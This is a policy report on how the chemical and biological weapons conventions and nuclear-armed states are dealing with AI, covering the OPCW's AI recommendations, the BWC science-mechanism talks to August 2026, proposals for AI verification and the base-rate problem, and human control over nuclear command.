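In Recommendation 6, the group calls for a list of indicators to help national authorities recognise misuse of AI. Its four examples are acquiring or making toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, sending unusual requests to a synthesis-planning service, hiding one's identity when asking sensitive questions, and moving quickly through designs for new ingredients. The Secretariat could complete the list in workshops with experts from states parties. The group also counts accidents as misuse, for example when a user lacks the expertise to recognise a dangerous result.

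None of these signs proves bad intent. A researcher looking for an antidote has good reason to ask about poisons, and drug companies routinely test new designs quickly. A company may also hide its identity to keep a product secret from competitors. The signs are more useful for choosing which cases to examine more closely than for accusing anyone.

It is also unclear how the authorities would get the information. The company that runs a planning service can see unusual requests, but the national authority usually cannot, and the Convention does not oblige companies to report what their customers type. A state could require such reports by law, but it would then have to settle questions of privacy and trade secrets. When people run free software on their own computers, there may be no company that can see their requests.

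### Contact with software vendors

In Recommendation 4, the group therefore calls on the Secretariat to keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The Secretariat would record what each tool can do, who has access and what safeguards exist. It would then approach the vendors, explain the Convention and encourage better controls.

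The group says vendors could verify who their customers are and what they want the tool for, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. It took these ideas largely from proposals about biological tools and suggests that similar measures could work in chemistry.

This proposal is inexpensive, and the OPCW could start on it soon. Many small software firms may never have heard of the Convention, and some might add an identity check if someone explained the risk. But a vendor that prefers to keep its service open can ignore the advice. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It suggests that the organisation could still help write certification standards, which would help customers recognise responsible vendors, and that it should join wider discussions about regulating AI.

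Recommendation 5 adds partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals. The OPCW did something similar when it helped develop The Hague Ethical Guidelines for the responsible practice of chemistry.

### Pairing and training states

In Recommendation 16, the group proposes that the Secretariat pair states that have advanced AI with states that are just beginning to use it. The OPCW has supported laboratories in developing countries since 2002, and its present programme matches them with stronger laboratories that provide advice and training. In a similar partnership for AI, the stronger partner could offer courses, software, data and computing power, while the other would explain what it needs and which tools fail under local conditions.

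In Recommendation 15, the group proposes a training programme open to all states parties. It would cover current AI capabilities, signs of misuse, data management and protection, and simulations for chemical emergencies. The group accepts that many states could not afford the whole package, and advises them to start with basic rules for handling data and training in recognising misuse. It also proposes a shared collection of anonymised data that researchers in any member state could use.

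Both are proposals that depend on governments volunteering. A country with advanced AI must be willing to share its people and tools, and its partner must trust it enough to accept them. Laboratory partnerships have a clear goal because a test can show whether a laboratory analyses samples correctly. The group has not defined a comparable test of whether a country uses AI well, so it would be harder to tell whether an AI partnership had worked.

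### What the report cannot do and what it leaves out

The group's recommendations do not bind states, companies or the Director-General. Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slide presentation of the findings, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the group's work as purely scientific and technical and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and the states parties. The Secretariat can use its existing powers to follow the research, write to companies and draft a list of indicators. It needs money to build the declaration system or hire data scientists, and the states themselves would have to approve any new duty placed on them.

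The group did not propose such a duty. It did not ask states to declare automated laboratories or report suspicious use of AI, and it did not suggest changes to inspection rules. This fits the group's technical mandate, but the recommendations mostly help the OPCW to know more without giving it more authority to act on what it learns.

The group also gives less attention to general-purpose chatbots than to specialised chemical software. It warns that people could misuse large language models and mentions the Frontier Model Forum's work on chemical and biological threats, but none of its 16 recommendations is for the OPCW to test these models or examine their developers' tests. The OPCW employs chemists who could judge whether a dangerous answer would work, a skill that AI companies and national institutes may need.

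The group lists cyberattacks on chemical plants and the malicious use of automated weapons as security concerns but proposes no specific measures against either. An AI system that helped an attacker release chemicals from an existing factory would not need to design a poison.

In Recommendation 14, the group wants the Secretariat to prepare for future threats by exploring AI tools that could identify unknown chemical weapons and ways of making them from unlisted ingredients. The results could help states update the schedules and adapt their detectors, but they would also be dangerous if someone used them to make weapons. The report has general rules for protecting sensitive data, but the recommendation does not specify which states, if any, could see the findings, or how much the OPCW could publish.

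### What has happened since March 2026

The OPCW released the report on 11 March 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The Executive Council was meeting in The Hague from 10 to 13 March. Arias told the Council in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that the whole framework of disarmament and arms control remained under pressure.

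Under the group's terms of reference, the Scientific Advisory Board then considers the group's findings and advises the Director-General, and the two decide together whether the group should continue. The OPCW (2025) summary of the group's third meeting was a paper for the board's fortieth session, which the organisation scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026. The Director-General normally answers the board in writing, as Arias did in an OPCW (2025) paper for the states parties after the board's April 2025 session. In that answer, the Director-General can endorse a recommendation and direct the Secretariat to carry it out, but cannot supply money that the members have not provided.

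The timing was awkward because Arias was about to leave. Britain had already thanked him at his last annual conference and congratulated Sabrina Dallafior on the Executive Council's support for her appointment (UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*). She therefore became responsible for most of the recommendations, which she had not commissioned.

Governments were broadly friendly to the work before the report came out. At the November 2025 conference, the Republic of Korea praised the advisory board and stressed the "dual nature" of AI in its statement on emerging technologies, *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Britain took a similar view a year later. But the states parties do not appear to have adopted the 16 recommendations or budgeted for them at the November 2026 conference.

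By then the OPCW was so short of money that it was about to suspend some operations. New AI posts would be hard to justify while inspectors wait for travel money. The declaration system might save staff time in the long run, but organisations that built similar systems had to invest heavily at the start.

Donors could pay for some of the work, as they did for the research competition and the working group. In March 2026, the OPCW announced contributions of 83,000 euros from South Korea and almost 200,000 euros from Japan for its activities. Sums like these might pay for workshops on misuse indicators or a small trial of the declaration system. But a permanent team of AI specialists needs income that continues after donors stop giving.

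The next review conference is due in 2028, five years after the last. The advisory board customarily prepares a science and technology report for each conference, and AI will almost certainly be a major topic in the next one. The 2026 findings will need updating by then, since the group concluded that no single assessment could keep up with the technology. The conference could ask the Secretariat to build the declaration system, give it a clearer role in dealing with AI companies, or urge states to pass their own reporting rules. States usually seek consensus on the final document, but they did not reach it in 2018 or 2023.

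## Will the Biological Weapons Convention get a body that follows AI?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no counterpart to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Its members have been negotiating one since 2023, and by August 2026 they had agreed, at least provisionally, on most of the text. But the new body is part of a larger package that any state can block. The negotiators' last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

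### Why nobody has the job now

Under Article XII of the treaty, states are meant to consider new science and technology when they review how the treaty works, about every five years. Between reviews, no body is responsible for assessing developments such as AI. According to the International Science Council (2025), a worldwide association of scientific organisations, states have relied on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from national delegations. A programme for 2018 to 2020 added a two-day expert meeting on science each year (United Nations, 2019). Two days is enough time for briefings and national statements, but hardly enough for a study like the OPCW's 120-page report on AI.

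Governments with strong research institutes can follow AI developments themselves, while others depend on what those governments and outside groups choose to present. The International Science Council therefore wants a permanent mechanism that would advise all states parties, whatever their scientific resources.

The idea is at least a decade old. In 2016 Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee and the United States submitted a paper on what makes a science review effective, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2016), a network of science academies. Russia's more recent objections mostly concern how such a body would work and who it would report to.

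The network later held a trial run of an advisory body, with AI as the test topic. Participants discussed what AI could mean for biosecurity and for international cooperation under the treaty, first together and then in two smaller groups (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024). They endorsed a report of the exercise but did not try to write recommendations. The trial therefore skipped what may be the hardest step, agreeing on advice that governments might dislike.

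### What the 2022 review conference asked for

The 2022 review conference set up a working group open to all states parties and asked it to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. The group's seven topics include verification, national laws and help for a state that has suffered an attack. The conference separately asked the group to work out two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and the other to support international cooperation. The group has 15 meeting days a year. The conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

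In December 2024 the Chair proposed a special conference to establish both mechanisms, but one state party objected, according to UNODA's yearbook. The group also ended its December 2025 session without adopting a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). To keep up momentum, it moved a week of talks from its August session to February 2026.

### How the science mechanism would work

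The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the Chair submitted that October, sets out the design in detail, though negotiators have since changed parts of it. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the design as a hybrid because it combines a large body that every state can join with a small committee that does more of the technical work.

| Part | Members | Meetings | Task |
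|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that nominates one | Four days a year | Broad review of the chosen topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | Two meetings a year, three days each | Findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts each, including outsiders | As needed | Advice on one narrow question |

States would nominate candidates for the Reporting Committee, and the review conference would appoint them after consultations. Members would serve as independent experts and not represent their governments. The October 2025 draft calls for a spread of scientific fields and regions and a balance of men and women. It suggests drawing members from research institutes, universities, biological companies and military organisations, but does not mention AI companies. Staff of AI companies could still join a temporary working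 group or speak to one as invited experts.

If states wanted to know whether AI models that design genomes could soon produce viruses that infect people, the review conference would first have to agree by consensus on a broad theme that covers the question. National experts in the Review Group would then discuss the topic for four days and write a general review. Next, the Reporting Committee would study the same topic and draft findings and recommendations.

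If the committee decides that it needs people who have trained such models, it could recommend a temporary working group, much like the one that wrote the OPCW's AI report. Under the October 2025 draft, the Chair of the mechanism would put the proposal to all states in writing, and it would pass if none objected by a deadline, so a single government could stop the study. The group would also need enough money to start, some of which might have to come from voluntary donations.

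All these bodies would adopt their reports by consensus but include minority views. The Chair of the negotiations modelled the reporting powers on those of the OPCW's advisory board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), and delegates then debated what consensus should mean in a scientific report. If every expert had to accept every sentence, one person could remove an unwelcome finding. Recording dissent makes this less likely. Speakers at a UNIDIR event, who had experience of other advisory bodies, said that recording disagreement is often more useful than hiding it.

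The mechanism would only give advice. Its terms of reference include no right to demand information from governments or AI companies, so it would have to rely on published research and what experts are willing to share. It would also have few staff. The treaty's support unit has four posts, and the draft would add three. One passage assigns the new posts to all the tasks in the package, while another reserves three for the science mechanism.

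### What the draft says about AI

The October 2025 draft does not name AI in its recommendations on science or in the mechanism's terms of reference. It encourages states to keep "continuous vigilance over developments in emerging and converging technologies", to share what they learn, and to scan voluntarily for technologies that someone could misuse. AI fits this description. The mechanism would advise on developments that pose a significant risk, on those that could help carry out the treaty, and on how countries and international bodies govern new science. Its work on governance would let it compare national rules for AI tools used in biology.

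General wording will go out of date more slowly than a list of technologies, but it does not guarantee AI a place on the agenda. A state that did not want the mechanism to examine AI could oppose the theme at the review conference, and these passages provide no way to overrule it.

### Why the science body depends on a cooperation fund

Besides banning biological weapons, the treaty gives states parties the right, under Article X, to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Many developing countries think this part of the bargain has been neglected. During the protocol negotiations that collapsed in 2001, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, already wanted a committee to oversee cooperation.

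Under the cooperation mechanism proposed in the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, a steering group of 20 states would recommend projects such as laboratory training and disease surveillance. The annual meeting of states parties, sitting for up to a day as an advisory group, would approve the whole list at once. A voluntary fund would pay for the projects, and governments that receive help would contribute 5 or 10 per cent of the cost if they could. The fund could also help countries benefit from new science, which might include AI tools for detecting outbreaks.

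CBW Events reported in August 2025 that neither mechanism was likely to pass without the other. Some governments care most about early warning of dangerous science, while others want access to technology. The second group might see a body that only studied dangers as a source of arguments for stricter export controls. Linking the mechanisms gives each side something to lose if the talks fail.

Because of the link, a quarrel over donors or export licences can also hold up a science body that most delegations support. Delegates have tried to make the two mechanisms mirror each other, so a change to one can reopen debate on the other. On 18 August 2026, for example, Russia asked to move a sentence about where the science bodies would meet, to match the layout of the text on cooperation. Germany wanted to keep the original paragraph, the United States was willing to delete it, and China suggested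 moving it elsewhere. The delegates eventually accepted a new Russian sentence saying the meetings would take place in person in Geneva.

### The August 2026 session

Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the working group, opened the session on 17 August by talking about AI. He mentioned recent reports of AI-designed viruses, apparently referring to the bacteriophage experiment. According to CBW Events, he warned of a gap between such abilities and states' collective capacity to govern them, and told delegates that "closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters."

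AI then came up mainly at side events. UNODA's programme for 20 August lists a briefing on the biological risks of advanced models by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which organised it, had a 45-minute slot before the day's negotiations. Briefings like this give diplomats recent information, but nobody has to produce an assessment that states can use later.

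In the main hall, delegates worked through a draft that marked formally agreed text in green and text agreed in informal talks in yellow. Formally agreeing the yellow text should have been easy, but a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others followed. Meyer asked why governments sent people to informal talks if they would not stand by the results.

Russia withheld confirmation of several passages on the science mechanism, including one on a reserve list of up to ten experts. It argued that another delegation was refusing to confirm a different paragraph that everyone had accepted informally, and that all the informally accepted text, marked yellow, should be confirmed and marked green at the same time. Meyer replied that only Russia held this position, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript.

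France suggested grouping the remaining problems by theme. Meyer was doubtful at first, but on Wednesday he announced seven groups of issues for private talks. Talks began on five of them: trade restrictions, confidence-building measures, verification, the cooperation fund and the science mechanism.

By the end of the week, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow. The second day's figure of 90.6% covered only green text, so the two are not directly comparable. Neither is a good measure of how close the talks are to success, because the hardest disputes are in the remaining text. Delegations also accepted the green text on the assumption that they would later agree on everything, and they can withdraw their consent if they do not.

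### How often the science body would report

On Tuesday delegates argued over whether the Reporting Committee should report to states every year or only at the review conference. Because AI changes so quickly, the choice may matter more than any other detail of the committee's design. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the 2022 review conference was meeting, and the next conference is in 2027.

Russia wanted the reports to go to the review conference, noting that Article XII assigns the conference the review of scientific progress. Cuba also opposed giving the annual meeting of states parties a role. Iran wanted the 25-member committee to submit its work to the Review Group, in which every state can have an expert, before it went to the conference.

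The United States proposed yearly reports to the annual meeting. Britain argued that holding five reports back for a single conference would seriously undermine the advice. France, Germany, Panama, Singapore and South Korea also supported more frequent reporting, and Niger suggested annual reports followed by a combined one before each review conference.

A small group led by Pakistan found a compromise the next day. The Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the review conference would receive a five-year compilation. This gave Britain and others annual advice and largely kept the order Iran wanted. However, the committee's findings would pass through a much larger body that also works by consensus, which could weaken them.

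### Who counts as an independent expert

The draft would require members of the Reporting Committee and of any temporary working group to declare conflicts of interest. Meyer wondered what would happen if an expert lied, and whether the expert or the government that had nominated them would be to blame. Russia saw no need for the rule, saying that governments should check their own candidates and that opponents could use unfounded accusations to block an expert's work.

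Canada replied that scientists make such declarations routinely and that they are not meant as a punishment. Poland said it had never seen a state abuse the similar rule for the OPCW's advisory board. India suggested making the declaration voluntary, but Panama feared this could undermine the mechanism. The United States pointed out that people with useful experience often have interests to declare, and that governments should know about those interests when they weigh the advice.

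The American point applies especially to AI. The same problem arose with the company members of the OPCW's AI working group. Delegates did not agree on the rule that day.

Delegations also disagreed about how to word the requirement that experts be chosen fairly. Niger wanted a firm promise of equitable geographical representation and won broad support, including from Iran and China. Most speakers also wanted to mention gender balance, though Iran preferred a reference to equal opportunities for men and women. The United States rejected all of these phrases and was the only delegation to stay outside the consensus.

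### Disputes that remained open

At the start of the session, Meyer put off two of the hardest questions. One was which decisions in the package's new activities should require consensus. If the small bodies need unanimity even for routine decisions, one member could stop their work, but under majority voting, a state might fear that others would use the mechanism against it.

The other question was how much power to give the annual meeting of states parties. The October 2025 draft would have let this meeting manage the science mechanism and appoint its chair and vice-chairs. By August 2026, the text had the Review Group choose these officers from among its own members. Russia, Iran and Cuba resisted giving the annual meeting a larger role, at least in science reporting. But if only the review conference can give instructions, the mechanism may have to wait years for permission to take up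 an unexpected development.

On Tuesday Meyer also set aside the issue of trade restrictions, which CBW Events calls probably the most challenging. Some importing countries want to contest refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale could help someone make a weapon. The draft refers to "unilateral coercive measures", which essentially means economic and trade sanctions.

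India led a small group that drew on wording from earlier review conferences and from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The group avoided naming particular measures because countries disagreed strongly about them. By Friday delegates had accepted a paragraph that recalled earlier understandings on restrictions, along with one of its two sub-paragraphs, but the other remained open.

Delegations disagreed about who may pay into the cooperation fund. The European Union is not a party to the treaty, so a rule that limited donations to states parties would exclude it. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. The United States objected to donations from anyone other than states parties, but every other delegation that spoke in Tuesday's main session favoured a wider group of donors. CBW Events found the American reasons unclear and thought they might reflect a change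 of policy.

India reminded delegates that the original idea was to finance the fund from members' compulsory dues. It had already accepted voluntary contributions to help reach agreement, and wanted to balance the need to attract donors against concerns about where the money came from. Delegates also disagreed about how far donors should take part in the steering group, and India proposed moving outside donors to the larger advisory group.

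China's priority was for the report to acknowledge the Tianjin guidelines, which are named after a Chinese city and set out principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The United States proposed deleting the reference, Russia opposed the deletion, and Iran suggested that states merely "take note" of the guidelines. China answered that it had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of "endorse" and would not weaken the wording further.

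On verification, the United States, which has proposed using AI to check compliance, questioned references to legally binding measures. India wanted any arrangement to treat all states equally. By Friday delegates had agreed on most of what a future working group on verification would discuss.

Alignments shifted during the week. Russia and Iran had announced shortly before the session that they would cooperate more closely on the treaty, but the United States sided with Russia on deleting one paragraph about the science bodies. On Friday, Iran and the United States asked for more time to study a proposal on confidence-building measures and accepted a revised version that afternoon.

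### What December could decide

The talks have so far neither produced a final report nor failed. The group has five more working days in its December session, which is followed by the annual meeting of states parties from 14 to 16 December. That meeting will set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

Even if the group adopts its report, the science mechanism will not exist until states approve it, again by consensus, at the review conference or an earlier special conference. Meyer has warned that leaving too much detail for later might delay some measures until the following review conference in 2032. If states create the mechanism in 2027 and choose its members promptly, it could probably deliver a first report in 2028. The October 2025 draft would require each review conference to renew the mechanism's mandate.

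If states fail to agree on the missing sentences, the text they have already agreed would lose its standing. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference that created the working group, told delegates in August that he was optimistic and that they had made huge progress. He also warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought states would fall back to where they were in 2021 and would not repeat the effort.

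Richard Guthrie of CBW Events likewise doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum might work better. Guthrie adds that final compromises often come only when time has almost run out, though other talks have failed because negotiators left too much for the last days.

Without the mechanism, diplomats would keep learning about AI from national papers, side events and outside experts. The OPCW's advisers could examine how AI affects toxins, but no treaty body would be permanently responsible for doing the same for viruses and bacteria.

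## Could AI verify the ban on biological weapons?

The science body under negotiation would advise states about technology, but it would not check whether any of them is secretly making biological weapons. The last serious attempt to create a system for checking ended in 2001. In September 2025, US President Donald Trump proposed using AI to carry out such checks.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

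From 1995, the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. Under the last draft, each state would have declared its most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have visited some of them and investigated suspected breaches.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft and that no amendment would fix it. He argued that the visits would do little to expose cheating but could reveal biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. The US government also worried that the text would weaken export controls on biological equipment. The talks worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended them, although CBW Events (2025) notes that some delegates wanted to continue.

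Software that analyses public information would avoid some of these objections, since nobody would have to enter a laboratory. But it would have the same difficulty telling peaceful work from hostile work, because the two often use the same equipment and methods.

### What the United States has proposed

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification ...". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", though scientists still dispute where the virus came from. He did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor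 the State Department published a plan.

Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The praise did not commit Russia to anything, and in December its procedural objections reduced the annual meeting of states parties to a single day.

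That day, 15 December, the US delegation held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised the "potential" of AI and other technologies to help with verification and enforcement. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, then said AI could help states complete their annual transparency reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, help trace its source, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

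The Trench reports that verification came up only in DiNanno's last paragraph, and that he did not connect it with AI. He called for "new thinking" about measures that might eventually lead to effective verification. Officials from three other departments spoke mostly about medicines, pandemic monitoring and technical standards. When a campaigner asked how anyone would ensure that such a system worked and kept states' confidence, the speakers avoided the question.

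Richard Guthrie wrote in *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (CBW Events, 2025) that many aspects of the proposal were unresolved, but he saw DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level attention. A writer at The Trench who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years could remember only three earlier appearances by American officials of that rank.

The United States submitted no working paper on its proposal to the December 2025 session. CBW Events reported that when the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper submitted was Iran's, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. As of late August 2026, no American working paper, dedicated budget or prototype appeared to be public.

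The administration may not have the staff to develop one. At the end of Joe Biden's presidency, about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity in the White House. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which reports on a Washington Post article, describes a much smaller group that includes a junior research fellow, a part-time RAND employee and an Air Force physician.

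### What such a system could do

Outside analysts have provided most of the detail about how AI might check compliance. They have suggested several uses, each of which needs information that somebody else controls.

| Use | Information needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing transparency reports | This year's reports, earlier reports, national laws | Governments and the BWC's support unit |
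| Searching open sources | Scientific papers, patents, budgets, procurement notices | Publishers, patent offices, public websites |
| Watching trade | Customs records, export licences, purchases of equipment | Governments, companies, sellers of commercial data |
| Screening DNA orders | Ordered sequences and customers' identities | Companies that make DNA |
| Tracing an attack or outbreak | Samples, genetic sequences, patient records | Hospitals, laboratories and the affected state |

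Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* gives two examples of what software might detect. A laboratory could suddenly change what it buys, or a research centre that used to publish often could stop. Either might indicate secret weapons work, but the laboratory may have won a new grant, and the research centre may have signed a contract with a drug company that wants to protect its results. The software would therefore produce leads for a human analyst, who could recommend asking the government for an explanation.

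To trace an attack, AI could compare a germ's genetic sequence with known strains and look for signs of engineering. But investigators would need samples and records quickly from the country where people fell ill, and these can be hard to get. In 2025, the World Health Organization's advisers reported that China had still not supplied much of the information they had requested about the origins of COVID-19.

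### Annual transparency reports

The most practical proposal concerns the confidence-building measures, which are reports on laboratories, outbreaks, vaccine plants and biodefence work that states have exchanged since 1987. The reports are voluntary, and many governments do not send them. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that 60 of the 189 states parties reported every year since 2020, 76 reported in some of those years, and 53 did not report in any of them. As of mid-2025, 35 had never sent a report.

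Smith and colleagues attribute these gaps more to a lack of staff than to political resistance. One official may have to collect information from the health, agriculture, science, defence and interior ministries. A language model could extract the relevant facts from their documents, put them in a standard format and draft the annual report. If last year's report listed a high-security laboratory that is missing from this year's draft, the software could warn the official. The laboratory may have closed or changed its name, or the official may have forgotten it.

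Such software would mainly help honest governments report more fully. A government hiding a weapons programme could use it to make its false report more consistent.

Smith and colleagues found no use of AI so far for these reports or for states' reports under Security Council Resolution 1540. Their examples of working systems come from related fields. A South Korean agency uses software to help with the initial classification of nuclear exports, and Australia's defence department offers exporters a chatbot that explains the export rules but may give wrong answers. Officials still make the legal decisions in both cases. Drug manufacturers use AI to detect when production departs from the expected pattern.

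Secrecy would also limit a system that compared reports from many countries. Georgetown Security Studies Review cites figures from the BWC's support unit showing that 113 states submitted reports, but 74 of them restricted access. Other states parties can read the restricted reports but the public cannot, so a university or company that built such a system could use reports from only 39 states, about a fifth of the membership.

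An AI system that relies on public information would have the most data on the countries that publish most, and might flag them more often for that reason. Some governments might respond by publishing less. A system run by the support unit could also use the restricted reports, but only if states allowed it and paid for the work.

### Why most alarms would be false

Secret biological weapons facilities are presumably rare, so even an accurate tool could be wrong about most of the sites it flags. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The following example uses invented numbers.

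Suppose 10,000 facilities worldwide have relevant equipment and 10 of them secretly work on weapons. A tool flags 95% of the illicit facilities and 2% of the legitimate ones.

- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 on average
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200
- Share of alarms that are correct: 9.5 ÷ 209.3 = about 4.5%

More than 95% of flagged facilities would be innocent. Perfect detection would barely help, because the tool would find all 10 illicit sites but still raise about 200 false alarms. Its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% for roughly half the alarms to be correct.

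The tool would still narrow the search. A facility chosen at random has a one in 1,000 chance of being illicit, compared with about one in 22 for a flagged facility. If analysts ran a second, equally accurate check on the flagged sites, about nine illicit sites and four legitimate ones would remain. That result holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a company that guards its trade secrets might look suspicious in both its publications and its purchases.

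Nobody knows the real error rates. To measure them, developers would need many confirmed examples of secret weapons facilities, and the few well-documented ones come mostly from twentieth-century programmes, such as the Soviet Union's and Iraq's. A modern programme might look quite different. Someone could also plant misleading information online to hide a facility or draw suspicion to an innocent one.

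### What would have to follow an alarm

Inspectors would need to visit the flagged facilities to separate true alarms from false ones. They might have to examine equipment and records, interview staff and take samples. Visiting all 209 flagged sites in the example would take about four years at one visit a week. The inspectors would also need a legal right to enter, rules to protect trade secrets and military information, and a body that could judge what they found.

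The BWC provides none of this. Even with inspectors, some cases would remain unclear, because a state can clean a site quickly and present its work as vaccine or defensive research.

A state can ask for consultations under Article V of the treaty or complain to the Security Council. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a procedure that would start before either. The government concerned would be told of the alarm and the reasons for it, and would have time to reply in writing. If questions remained, other states could ask for consultations. This could clear up many honest mistakes, but a government with something to hide could give a false answer or none.

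In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. Russia tried both existing routes for such complaints. The consultations ended without an agreed conclusion, and the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. An AI analysis would probably not have settled the dispute, since each side would have questioned the other's data.

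The same distrust would affect any decision about who runs the system. If the United States ran it alone, other governments could treat its alarms as American accusations. The State Department already publishes a yearly report accusing Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological weapons programmes. States would have more reason to trust a shared system if their own experts could examine the data and test the software, but full disclosure would also help a state violating the ban learn what to avoid.

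### Whether the idea is still worth pursuing

Smith and colleagues are sceptical about using AI to judge compliance. The public information is incomplete and easy to misread, and states have no agreed way to assess or challenge the software's findings. They warn that without common standards, AI could increase disagreement. They see more value in tools that help officials with reporting and record-keeping.

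Fluegel accepts most of the technical objections but thinks the speech matters because the United States, which had for decades resisted high-profile plans to strengthen the treaty, suddenly showed interest. He suggests that other states offer Trump something he might want, such as a chance to supply American AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and reporting. That could also help meet those countries' demand for more cooperation under Article X.

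The political argument has weakened. Fluegel himself warned in December 2025 that the opportunity could disappear if nobody followed up on the speech, and by late August 2026 the United States appeared to have published no detailed proposal. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the American delegation also tried in February 2026 to limit the planned talks on verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them.

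More modest uses do not depend on the United States. The International Science Council (2025) argues that verification cannot give a simple yes-or-no answer. It proposes combining the transparency reports with outbreak reports to the World Health Organization and information collected under Resolution 1540 to build confidence, deter violations, and detect them when a particular event raises suspicion. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests a voluntary one-year trial using only reports and public data. Its organisers could measure whether reports became more complete, how many questions the alarms prompted, and whether governments answered them.

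A panellist's recommendations in UNIDIR (2026) include a digital exercise in which states would use AI to search open sources and trade data for a simulated case. The BWC working group's draft already encourages practice runs of verification measures, which in the past have usually been mock inspections of real sites. In a simulation, the organisers would know which facilities were hiding something, so they could count missed cases and false alarms. A real violator would probably be harder to find than an invented one, but the exercise would give states some measured error rates to discuss.

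## What have states agreed about AI and the use of nuclear weapons?

At least six of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. These declarations have no legal force, and nobody has the authority to check whether governments comply with them. None of the nine voted for the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution demanding such control.

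Few people, if any, argue for letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. The dispute is about how much of the work leading up to that decision humans must do themselves, and who may set the rules.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects in flight. Computers have sorted these signals since the Cold War, mostly by rules that programmers wrote in advance. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a research school in Singapore, uses the term AI for systems that instead learn from large datasets.

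Political leaders, military officials and AI specialists from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) between January 2022 and December 2024, in a series of talks called the Normandy P5 Initiative. They did not negotiate for their governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a policy brief that grew out of the talks, calls threat detection the main function of AI in NC3. AI could distinguish a launch from background noise and merge satellite, radar and other data into one picture. Decision-support software could then list possible responses and predict the outcome of each. AI could also monitor the networks that carry warnings and orders, and respond automatically to intruders.

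An early mistake in this chain can mislead the leader even if every later program works perfectly. Suppose one program mistakes a civilian rocket for a missile. Another estimates where it will land, a third ranks the available responses, and the leader receives a clear, well-written briefing about an attack that is not happening.

Developers would have trouble ruling out such mistakes. No nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945, so developers have to train and test their systems on exercises, simulations and invented data. A system that does well on these may still fail in a real crisis. RSIS adds that an adversary could tamper with the training data, for example to make the system ignore certain threats, and that nobody might notice until a crisis. Because real attacks are so rare, the base-rate problem in the search for secret biological weapons sites applies here too.

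### How much a person in the loop controls

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and some of that time passes before anyone can be confident it is coming. A leader who wants the option of firing back before it lands may have only minutes to decide.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the warning. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. Petrov could check the satellite warning against the radar, but if software had merged the two into a single estimate, he might never have seen that the radar showed nothing.

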